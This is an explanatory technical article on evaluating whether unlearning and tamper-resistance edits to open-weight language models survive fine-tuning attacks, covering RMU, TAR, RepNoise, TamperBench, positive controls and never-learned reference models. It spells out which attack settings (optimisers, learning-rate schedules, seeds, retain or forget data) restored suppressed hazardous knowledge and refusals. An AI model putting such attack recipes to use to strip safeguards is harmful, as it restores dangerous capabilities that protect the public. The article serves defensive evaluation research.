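# Testing whether safety edits to open-weight models last: fine-tuning attacks, weight distances and control edits

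## What a claim of tamper resistance says

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them, and they determine how the model responds to any input. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through a website or a programming interface. Before releasing an open-weight model, some developers make a safety edit, which is a change to the weights intended to remove or block a harmful capability, such as knowledge useful for building a biological weapon. Tamper resistance is how well that edit survives deliberate changes to the released model.

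The edit matters so much because few other protections survive publication. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and withdraw a version that goes wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had over three million monthly downloads when the paper was written and which nobody can recall. Developers can ship filters alongside open weights, but a filter is separate software that anyone with the model can leave switched off.

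Casper and colleagues also accept that enough fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller dataset) will undo any model's safeguards. A claim of tamper resistance is therefore a claim about how much data, computation and skill an attacker needs to restore the capability, which the phrase "cannot easily be restored" does not specify.

### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

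Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests but is not designed to remove the underlying knowledge. In their review of earlier attacks in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) note that jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past the refusal, can defeat this training, as can fine-tuning on a handful of examples.

Unlearning goes after the knowledge itself. It trains or edits a finished model so that the model loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. The developer needs two collections of text: a forget set, whose influence should go, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built one of the standard methods, which they called CUT and which most later work calls RMU. For biology their forget set was a corpus of research papers and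 their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The method compares the model under training with a frozen copy of the original, looking at the activations (the intermediate values a model computes on the way to its answer) at one chosen layer. It minimises a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

On forget text, L_forget is the squared distance between the new model's activations and a target, which is the original activations shifted in a direction that represents a novice's level of knowledge. On retain text, L_retain is the squared distance between the new and original activations, so any drift there increases the loss. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. Neither term measures whether the facts remain recoverable from the weights. Li and colleagues also found that updating three layers was enough, which leaves every other layer unchanged.

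Filtering works earlier, on the training data, before there is a model to edit. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, screened documents with a list of flagged biological terms, in some versions used a classifier to recheck the matches, and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. Their strictest filter discarded 8.42% of the main training documents. The resulting models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards the team compared them with. However, a developer with a finished model would have to train again to use filtering, and results have been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which filtering did little for gpt-oss.

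### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

Knowledge is suppressed when the weights still encode it but the model does not produce it in ordinary use, and absent when the weights do not encode it. The two cases can look identical, because either model gives wrong answers to the same questions.

Language borrowed from databases makes the difference between removal and suppression harder to see. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a trained model doesn't store a fact as a record that an engineer could find and delete. They distinguish removing training data's influence on the weights from suppressing particular outputs, and argue that people who treat the two as interchangeable expect too much of both. A survey, *SoK* (2025), similarly sorts methods into "removal-intended" and "suppression-intended". The word "intended"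 is accurate because a method designed for removal may in practice only suppress outputs.

Deeb and Roger give the distinction an exact form. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. (It was 1948.) Imagine a second world in which the right answer is 1949, and train and then unlearn a model in each. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, nobody could tell from the final weights which world a model came from, beyond the random variation that training always brings. Write Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning procedure. Full removal then means

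I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that a model could not guess from general knowledge, and nobody is going to pretrain a large model in both worlds to check it. Deeb and Roger therefore used a substitute. They ran unlearning on a body of mutually independent facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. A model that had really lost the facts in the test should still have scored close to chance on them after the retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered at least 88% of their earlier accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the information.

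Other work supports this. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data, whereas a model retrained without that content ideally would not. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) investigates why this happens by erasing one logical clause from a network, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses, and measuring the direction in which the weights moved. Almost all of the movement was parallel to the change made by the erasure, which fits the idea that fine-tuning was undoing the edit. If random drift were bringing the clause back, the direction should have had little to do with the erasure.

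Removing documents from the training data also has limits. A model can generalise beyond its training data, as Bogen and colleagues stress, so it may still be able to infer some of what the removed documents contained. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An attacker who has the removed documents can also train the model on them.

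### Benchmarks and scores

A relearning attack fine-tunes an edited model further to try to bring back the removed knowledge. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, run it with retain data, with forget data, and with both together. If hazardous answers return after training on retain data alone, they must already have been in the weights, because the training did not supply them. If the attack uses forget data, the model may have learned some of the answers from that data.

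Testers also need to know how much the edit reduced the model's utility, which is its performance on tasks the edit was not meant to affect. They measure utility before and after the attack.

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP (Li and colleagues). Its multiple-choice questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, and each has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. (Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions; *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668 for the public dataset.) The questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics, but leave out the most sensitive material. A low score suggests that a model lacks what a weapon-builder would need, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model has it, since it may know the facts and be unable to combine them into a working plan.

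Researchers usually pair WMDP with MMLU, a general multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, to measure utility; *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) does this. Li and colleagues' results show why a single score is not enough. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, CUT lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% but MMLU only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Another method, LLMU, lowered biology by only 6 points and MMLU by 13. Although CUT's average loss on MMLU was small, the model lost much of its knowledge of the neighbouring subjects, introductory virology and computer security.

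A model could also score well above the 25% expected by chance without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore made a subset of 868 questions, dropping those that other models could answer from the options alone, and a second version that scores each answer separately so that the model cannot compare the options.

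TOFU, a benchmark built on 200 fictitious authors, avoids part of this difficulty. A model can only know about these authors if someone has trained it on their invented biographies, and testers can be sure which models have had that training. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) uses TOFU to evaluate the tests themselves.

The main score on TOFU in what follows is extraction strength, or ES. The tester gives the model a question plus the opening of the correct answer, and finds the shortest opening from which the model completes the rest word for word. If that opening is k tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the whole answer has n tokens, then, near enough,

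ES = 1 − k/n

For an answer of 20 tokens, a model that must be given the first 5 tokens scores 0.75, and one that must be given the first 18 scores 0.10. ΔES is the score after the attack minus the score before it. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a Llama model with one billion parameters, RMU lowered ES to 0.105, and fine-tuning on forget and retain data together then raised it to 0.742, a ΔES of 0.637. A model that had never seen the forgotten authors scored 0.064 before any attack, so the realistic floor for ES is slightly above zero.

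### Three edits with almost no recovery

In this invented example, a developer has a model that scores 58% on four-choice questions about hazardous topics. The developer tries three edits, then runs the same relearning attack on each edited model.

| Model | Hazardous score before attack | After attack | Change | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | not attacked | – | normal |
| Edit A, targeted unlearning | 30% | 32% | +2 | intact |
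| Edit B, random noise in the weights | 56% | 54% | −2 | nearly intact |
| Edit C, destructive change | 25% | 25% | 0 | at chance |

Only edit A is a candidate for removal, yet ranking the edits by how little the attack recovered puts B first, C second and A last, so that ranking is useless. The original model scored 33 points above chance. Edit A removed 28 of those points, and the attack restored 2. Edit B removed only 2, so the attack had almost nothing to restore, and the small further drop is a change that any extra training can cause. Edit C removed all 33, along with everything else the model could do. The example is not entirely artificial, since Chen and colleagues produced the pattern of edit B by adding random noise to a real model with 14 billion parameters.

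Anyone assessing a claim of tamper resistance should therefore first check whether the edit removed anything, by comparing the original model with the edited one before any attack. A report that gives only the change under attack omits this comparison. The next check is whether the edited model still works. If it scores 25% and its utility is at chance, it can no longer answer questions of any kind. An average utility score may hide damage close to the target, as it did with CUT and virology.

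It is harder to establish whether the attack worked. Edit A's two points could mean that the knowledge has gone, or that the attacker chose poor settings. One attack's failure is also weak evidence about a different attack. Li and colleagues concede that CUT does not prevent relearning in open models, where an attacker can retrain the weights, although two other tests suggested that it had removed the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the edited model's internal activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreak prompts succeeded in fewer than 50 steps against the original model but failed after 2,500 against the edited one. A failed attack is more informative if the same attack, at the same settings, succeeds on a model whose knowledge is known to be only suppressed.

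Edit A's 32% should also be compared with the score that a model without the knowledge would reach after the same attack. That score can't be worked out from edit A's position 7 points above blind guessing and 26 below the original. Such a model would pick up some points from general science and from clues in the wording of the options, and it might gain a few more during the attack. If it also reached 32%, edit A's 7 points above guessing would be no sign of hidden knowledge. If it stayed at 26%, the 6-point difference would need an explanation, which could be hidden knowledge.

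## Fine-tuning attacks and how their settings decide the result

The outcome of a relearning attack depends partly on settings the tester chooses. In 2025, researchers overturned the published results of two defences with changes as small as shuffling the training examples.

### The choices in a durability test

A tester begins with a threat model, which states what the attacker has and may do. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, delete some of its weights or interfere with its activations while it runs, and no test covers all of that. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare the problem with rating burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and claims about a model need similar limits. A developer might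 claim only that ordinary users will not accidentally remove a safeguard when they adapt the model. A claim that nobody can remove it on purpose is much harder to support, because one successful attack refutes it.

The tester then chooses the fine-tuning text. Using the forget set simulates an attacker who has the exact material the developer wanted the model to forget. Using other text on the hazardous subject simulates an attacker with less suitable material, and using the retain set or unrelated text simulates a user with no hazardous material.

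Fine-tuning proceeds in steps. At each step the software takes a small batch of examples and calculates, for every weight, how a slight change would affect the loss on that batch. These values together form the gradient, g. An optimiser turns the gradient into a change of the weights. In the simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the rule is

θ_new = θ_old − η · g

where θ stands for the weights and η is the learning rate. With too small a learning rate the model barely changes, and with too large a one the steps overshoot and wreck it. AdamW and Adagrad, two other common optimisers, also divide each weight's step by a measure of how large that weight's gradients have been so far. Gradients in large models are often tiny, so a learning rate that gives AdamW a substantial step can leave SGD almost where it started. A learning rate is therefore hard to interpret without the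 name of the optimiser. Many attackers would also use LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones.

The budget is the amount of training, which testers count in steps or epochs (passes through the whole dataset). A step count means little without the batch size, since 1,000 steps cover 64,000 examples at a batch size of 64 but only 32,000 at 32. The tester also needs to repeat the attack with different random seeds, because an attacker can try many of them. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, especially the order of the training examples.

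Evaluators score the model before and after the attack, using the same questions in the same format. They also measure utility, because the attack itself can break a model.

### TAR and its rehearsed attacks

A developer who expects attackers to fine-tune a model can simulate the attack during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method based on this idea, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), and applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters.

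The first of TAR's two stages is Random Mapping, an unlearning method that trains the model until its activations on hazardous text line up with random vectors. On its own, this stage hid the hazardous knowledge but did not stop fine-tuning attacks from recovering it. The model's score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 27.3% before the attacks to an average of 61.6% after them.

The second stage does the rehearsing. It looks for weights θ that minimise

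λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights an attacker would reach by fine-tuning from θ, and E is the average over a collection of simulated attacks. L_TR is a loss that is low when the attack has failed. L_retain keeps the model useful by penalising errors on harmless text and changes in the model's activations on that text. The two λ values set the balance between the two losses.

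The training loop repeats 750 times. Each time, it runs a simulated attack of 64 steps, measures L_TR at points along the way, and then adjusts the weights from which the attack started. Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would alter the result of the attack would take too much computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues approximate it by treating the attack as a fixed shift of the weights and applying the gradient measured after the shift directly to the starting weights.

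The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. The team first tried rewarding the defender whenever the attacker's loss was high, but the model learned to make that loss explode during the first few steps, after which the simulated attacker recovered. They then switched to entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If entropy is at its maximum after an attack, the attacker's model picks the next token at random. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

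Tamirisa and colleagues tested the edited models with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, varying the data, optimiser, learning rate, schedule, batch size and type of fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on the biology questions without a defence. RMU lowered this to 31.2%, but the attacks brought it back to 64.9% on average. TAR lowered it to 28.1%, and the same attacks raised it to only 35.2% on average. After the attacks, TAR averaged 27.1% on chemistry and 28.6% on cybersecurity. TAR also reduced accuracy on the unrelated subjects of MMLU by 10.6 percentage points on average across the three domains.

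The paper's claim about these results has changed. Qi and colleagues quote the first version as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on 28 test attacks. The revised version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues report that a two-stage attack broke the defence during development, so they added a short version of it to the attacks rehearsed in training. This improved the defence, lowering the average score after the two-stage attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. But it also suggests that the defence is strongest against attacks resembling those in its training, and nobody knows how many other attacks would break it.

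The authors also report that wherever TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, general accuracy was low too. They consider this acceptable because they see keeping the model useful as the attacker's problem. That is reasonable if the goal is deterrence, since a broken model is of little use to anyone, but a low hazardous score from a broken model is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

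### Small changes that reversed the results

Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that Rosati and colleagues published in the same year. RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful requests look like random noise. In the original tests, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the two teams' released models and code, and mostly kept to the kinds of attack each team had said its defence could withstand.

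They first reran the same attacks with different seeds. The RepNoise code had switched off the shuffling of training examples, so every run came out the same. With shuffling on and everything else unchanged, the worst of five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates tested. For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks five times each. The original paper had reported two of these as complete failures and the third as a partial success, with a biology score of about 45%. In the new runs, the highest score for each attack was above 60%. The original numbers fell within the range of the new ones, so the first team had not misreported anything, but had published single results for attacks whose scores vary widely between runs.

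Attacks on both defences also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the teams' own training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. For RepNoise, an error in the original code may partly explain the change. The code trained the model to reproduce the prompts and the padding between examples as well as the harmful answers. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used for training the defence and for attacking it. This overlap makes it hard to tell how far either the defence or the attack generalises to new questions.

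The most informative change was to the learning-rate schedule used to attack TAR. In the runs where TAR had seemed to resist the attack, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps because the gradients were very large. Qi and colleagues suspected that these steps were damaging the model. When they started the attack more gently and then let the learning rate decline, the loss fell smoothly towards zero and the biology score largely recovered. Much of TAR's apparent durability may therefore have come from destabilizing attacks with poorly chosen settings. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar early spike with a loss function they rejected, and had chosen entropy to avoid it.

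Sometimes an edited model showed hazardous knowledge without any attack. The standard WMDP test presents a bare question and compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on this test, the level expected from guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had people and GPT-4o separately read the answers. The score rose above 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to their retain data, which mistakenly contained a good deal of hazardous material, and the problem disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained. However, the new version was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

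Harmless fine-tuning has had conflicting results. Qi and colleagues found that 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful behaviour that RepNoise was supposed to have removed, and that training TAR on its own retain set restored much of the biology score. But Tamirisa and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, and its biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The biology retain set is closer to the forgotten material than the economics texts are, and the economics run used a tenth of the learning rate that Qi and colleagues used. Either difference could explain the conflict, and these two experiments cannot separate their effects.

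Qi and colleagues also criticise the way the TAR paper summarised its attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the paper's first version, 20 were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both succeeded. An average gives these successes little weight. If, to use invented numbers, 26 attacks left a model scoring 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be just under 28%, which is close to guessing, but an attacker who read the results would know which attack to choose. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case over attacks and seeds instead.

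Tamirisa and colleagues accepted the point about seeds and traced the problem to a fault in their data-loading software, which had been overriding the seeds they set. As a result, their test attacks presented examples in orders already used to train the defence. After fixing the fault, they saw the same variability at 1,000 steps. For 500-step attacks, they report that TAR withstood nearly all the attacks, whatever the order of the examples. The runs by Qi and colleagues lasted 1,000 steps, so they do not directly contradict this narrower claim. However, the revised results are still averaged across attacks, and now also across three seeds for each attack.

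### Searching over settings in TamperBench

The dispute over TAR did not settle how to choose attack settings fairly, since a defender can always pick an attack that fails and a critic can keep searching until one succeeds. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last for several hundred steps.

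In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) replace the hand-picked settings with an automatic search. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. For each attack on each model, software tried 40 combinations of settings. They then took the most harmful result among the runs in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, dropped by no more than 10%. The drop is relative, so a model that began at 45% had to finish at 40.5% or better.

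*TamperBench* measures harm with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer to a dangerous request from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Unlike the WMDP questions, StrongREJECT tests refusal. *TamperBench* does not examine unlearning or filtered training data, so its findings help show how to run a fair attack but are only indirect evidence about whether removed knowledge can stay removed.

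For each of the 21 models, the worst attack found in the search raised the harm score above 0.74 while staying within the limit on lost utility. These models included five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences. Of the five, the TAR version lowered the worst-case harm score the most, by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 18% before any attack, against about 45% for the original. Some of this loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit is measured from each model's score before the attack, so it does not account for damage the defence has already done.

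The limit on lost utility excludes attacks that raise a model's harm score but leave it too impaired to be much use to an attacker. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit and searched only for the highest harm score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The model complied with dangerous requests, but its answers would probably have been little practical help. A tester who does not check utility can overrate an attack as easily as a defence.

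An experiment with two attack strengths shows how much a defence's result depends on the attack budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defences against a weak LoRA attack, which was limited to 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. One of the defences, Booster, reduced the harm score after this attack on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, every model tested scored 0.82 or higher with either defence, with or without the tuning. Booster may still be useful where the main concern is a little harmful data in an otherwise ordinary dataset, but a release report that gave only the 0.07 score would mislead anyone worried about a determined attacker.

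One attack in the suite, which alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without retraining it, raised harm only mildly in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less than the harmful attacks did. The team found two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones. These searches were shorter and used one or two attacks each, so they provide little evidence about attacks that the team did not try at that size.

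### Learning rate, optimiser and data on a small model

Reporting only the best run of a search hides how the other settings would have turned out. For unlearning, Chen and colleagues show how settings affect the result by changing one at a time. They used the one-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, with a tenth of the authors as the forget set. The table gives extraction strength (ES) after one epoch of fine-tuning on forget and retain data together. NPO, the other method in the table, is an unlearning method that trains the model to avoid the forgotten answers.

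| Optimiser | Learning rate | RMU: ES | RMU: utility | NPO: ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | – | 0.035 | 0.581 | 0.085 |
| AdamW | 0.000005 | 0.047 | 0.584 | 0.104 |
| AdamW | 0.00001 | 0.461 | 0.587 | 0.137 |
| AdamW | 0.00002 | 0.611 | 0.592 | 0.259 |
| AdamW | 0.00005 | 0.358 | 0.550 | 0.270 |
| AdamW | 0.0001 | 0.134 | 0.445 | 0.134 |
| SGD | 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.581 | 0.091 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.0001 | 0.035 | 0.574 | 0.096 |
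| Adafactor | 0.0001 | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.086 |
| Adagrad | 0.0001 | 0.597 | 0.590 | 0.208 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU looks durable, with the score rising by only 0.012. Doubling the rate gives a rise of 0.426. At the highest rate the score is low again, but utility has fallen from 0.581 to 0.445, so the attack has damaged the model and the low score is weak evidence about what knowledge the model retained. A tester who tried only the lowest and highest rates would have found little recovery at either and might have concluded that RMU resists attacks over a twentyfold range of learning rates.

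The optimiser matters just as much. At a learning rate of 0.0001, plain SGD recovered nothing from RMU, while Adagrad took it to 0.597. Adafactor, which also adapts the step for each weight, more than halved the model's utility. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimiser matters more than the learning rate, but their experiment doesn't fully support this because it compared the optimisers only at the learning rate where AdamW was already doing damage. SGD needs a much larger rate to move the weights by the same amount, and it might have recovered a good deal with one. The safer conclusion is that a tester has to choose the optimiser and the learning rate together.

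The choice of attack data made the largest difference. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, fine-tuning the RMU model on retain data alone left its score at 0.039, and fine-tuning on forget data alone left it at 0.038. Using both gave the 0.461 in the table. NPO's scores followed the same order but differed less, at 0.097 with retain data, 0.093 with forget data and 0.137 with both. A paraphrased forget set recovered nothing from NPO, and the forget set mixed with general text recovered very little.

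RMU can be vulnerable even to an attacker who lacks the forget set. Chen and colleagues also attacked a separate RMU model, made from the same base model with the same forget set, and retain data alone raised that one from 0.056 to 0.291. The same attack thus had opposite results on two models made with the same method, so a test result applies to the particular model tested and may not hold for the method in general. All of these results come from single runs, and after what happened with TAR, small differences between them deserve little weight.

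### Why a test needs a positive control

Measuring utility after a failed attack shows whether the attack broke the model. To find out whether the attack was too weak, the tester needs a positive control, a case where a working test is known to give a positive result. For example, a medical laboratory runs its virus test on a sample known to contain the virus, and throws out the whole batch if that sample tests negative.

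The positive control for a relearning attack is a model whose knowledge is known to be suppressed but still present. The tester runs the attack on this model with exactly the settings used for the edited model. A failure to recover the edited model's knowledge counts in the edit's favour only if the attack recovers the control's knowledge and the control still works afterwards.

Chen and colleagues use a similar rule. They keep a setting only if at least one unlearning method gains 0.10 or more in extraction strength, because they consider other settings uninformative about robustness. In the table above, that leaves AdamW at the three middle learning rates, and Adagrad. AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0001 narrowly misses the threshold, with a gain of 0.099 for RMU. Attacking these RMU and NPO models with only retain data, or only forget data, produces gains well below the threshold.

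Their rule works because the methods they compared included RMU, which makes a good control. The attack took the RMU model to 0.461 but took a model that had never seen the forgotten authors only to 0.068. The material in the attack therefore cannot explain the recovery, so the RMU model must still have had the knowledge. A developer who tests only a new edit has no such comparison, and if the attack recovers nothing, they cannot use the rule to decide whether to credit the edit or discard the attack. Deliberately including a model whose knowledge is only suppressed is better than hoping that one of the tested methods happens to be weak.

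The control should start from the same base model, hide the same material and have about the same score before the attack. Success against the control is better evidence that the attack is strong if the control is fairly hard to reverse. Ordinary refusal training is so easy to undo that an attack far too weak for anything else can succeed against it.

Even so, a positive control would not have exposed the weakness in TAR. The RMU model and the model that had gone through only the first stage of TAR are both suitable controls, and the test attacks of Tamirisa and colleagues restored most of the biology score in each. Slightly different attacks then restored the knowledge in the full TAR model. A successful control shows that an attack can restore suppressed knowledge in general, but a defence may suppress knowledge in a way that resists one attack and not similar ones, particularly if it was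 trained against that kind of attack.

The tester therefore has to tune the attack against the edited model too, as Hossain and colleagues did with 40 trials for each pairing, and repeat the best settings with several seeds. It also helps to check the loss during the attack, because a sudden rise in the first steps, as with TAR, is a reason to try a gentler start before concluding that the defence works.

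The work is practical for small models but becomes less so as they grow. Chen and colleagues' shortest attack took about half an hour on a model with one billion parameters and over an hour on one with 14 billion. Forty trials would take about 20 hours on the small model and more than 40 on the larger one, and that covers only one kind of attack and one seed. Testers with limited resources can try fewer attacks if they narrow their published claim to match, but without the control they cannot tell whether the attacks they ran could have succeeded.

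## Comparison with models that never learned the material

A long enough fine-tuning attack with the forget data will teach almost any working model the material, even one that never learned it. The evaluation should therefore check whether the edited model learns it faster than a never-learned reference, a model trained without the forget set.

### The same attack on two models

In 2025 Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, turned this comparison into a criterion. The original model trains on the forget set and the retain set together. The reference starts from random weights and trains on the retain set alone, with the same procedure. The tester then fine-tunes the edited model and the reference in exactly the same way, using the retain set and sometimes a few forget examples as well, and scores both models on the forget examples that the attack left out. The result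 can be written as a difference:

excess = S(attack(edited model)) − S(attack(reference))

S is the score on the held-out forget examples. The edited model passes if the excess is zero or negative, allowing for random variation between runs. It should also keep its accuracy on ordinary test data.

### Relearning in an image classifier

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the criterion on small image classifiers, where training a reference model takes about three hours on one graphics card. The material to remove is also easier to identify in image data. For a language model, it is hard to say where hazardous biology ends and ordinary biology begins, or to find every document from which the model learned a given fact.

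Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 aeroplanes, and the choice of those 500 determines whether the test can detect anything. Most aeroplane pictures resemble others in the class, so a classifier will usually recognise one it has never seen. If the forget set contains typical pictures, the reference scores close to 100% before any attack, and no edited model can do noticeably better, however much it has retained. A random sample has the same problem because most of it is typical. The team therefore used published typicality scores to pick the 500 least typical aeroplanes. The reference recognised just under half of these, so an edited model could score well above it.

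Before the attack, several unlearning methods brought the edited model close to the reference. The attack was ten epochs of fine-tuning on the retain set alone. It raised accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes from about 50% to nearly 100% for three of the methods, while the reference stayed just under 50%. The three methods were SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabeling. SCRUB trains a model to move its outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and match them elsewhere. Circuit Breakers pushes the model's activations on forget examples away from their original values, and Random Relabeling trains on random labels.

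None of the 500 pictures was in the attack data. If more practice on other pictures were enough to improve the recognition of odd-looking aeroplanes, the reference should have improved too. The edited models must therefore have kept information about the forgotten pictures. The same contrast between the edited models and the reference appeared when the forget set was 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes.

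Membership inference, a common privacy test, had missed the problem. It uses a model's outputs to guess whether a given example was in the training data, and a score of 50% is no better than chance. The test scored 51.6% on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the reference, so by this measure SCRUB had succeeded.

Some methods resisted the attack better but still failed the test. One continues training on the retain set while shrinking the weights, and after 100 epochs it had lowered accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes to 41.8%. The attack raised this to 66.1%, far less than for SCRUB but still well above the reference. Siddiqui and colleagues link the better resistance to the distance the weights had moved, but Chen and colleagues dispute this. The method also saved little time, since each unlearning run took about two and a half hours and retraining took three.

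On Imagenette, a dataset of larger images, SCRUB scored 85.7% before the attack and 93.4% after it, while the reference fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. The gap between them grew from 18 points to 30. The paper's text describes this reference as staying close to 50%, but its table gives these higher figures.

Recovery was somewhat weaker when the team attacked with new images instead of the retain set. The original training examples seem to help restore what the model learned alongside them. An attacker who downloads a language model often lacks its training data, so the CIFAR result may overstate how much they could recover with harmless text.

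### Longer attacks on a language model

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. The model learns about these authors during fine-tuning, so the team could train a reference model with little compute by repeating that stage without the tenth of the authors to be forgotten.

Their attack used both forget and retain data, so unlike the CIFAR attack, it included the facts being tested. They ran it for up to ten epochs on models edited with RMU, NPO and their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning. Forget-Retain Pruning sets 3% of the weights in certain layers to zero, prioritising weights that matter more for forget data than for retain data. The table gives extraction strength (ES) for the reference and the pruned model, and each edited model's excess over the reference.

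| Epochs of attack | Reference: ES | Pruned model: ES | Pruned model: excess | NPO: excess | RMU: excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.052 | 0.069 | 0.393 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.161 | 0.077 | 0.116 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.203 | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.695 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.318 | 0.192 | 0.278 | 0.810 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.387 | 0.455 | 0.634 |

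Before the attack, the pruned model is almost indistinguishable from the reference. After one epoch, the pruned model scores 0.120 and the reference 0.068, and after ten epochs they score 0.752 and 0.365. Over the ten epochs, the pruned model's score rose by 0.690 and the reference's by 0.305, so a little under half of the pruned model's rise is what a model with no earlier knowledge would have learned from the attack. The obvious explanation for the rest is that the pruned model still had some knowledge of the authors.

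Chen and colleagues conclude that the knowledge eventually returns under every method, and that the methods differ in how fast this happens. Of the three edited models, the pruned one recovers least at every length of attack. But the reference model never learned the material and still reached 0.365, so the rise in an edited model's score mixes recovery with new learning. The pruned model scores slightly above the reference after one epoch and far above it after ten.

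RMU's column shows a weakness of the excess as a measure. The excess peaks at 0.810 after five epochs and then falls to 0.634, even though the RMU model has improved to 0.999. The RMU model had almost no room left to improve, while the reference model was still improving. With enough training, both models would approach 1 and the excess would approach zero, regardless of what the edit had left in the weights. The whole curve is needed because a tester who reported only a very long attack could make a poor edit look good.

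It also helps to compare how many epochs each model needs to reach a similar score. The pruned model needed one epoch to reach 0.120, and the reference needed about five to reach 0.126. The RMU model passed the reference's ten-epoch score within the first epoch.

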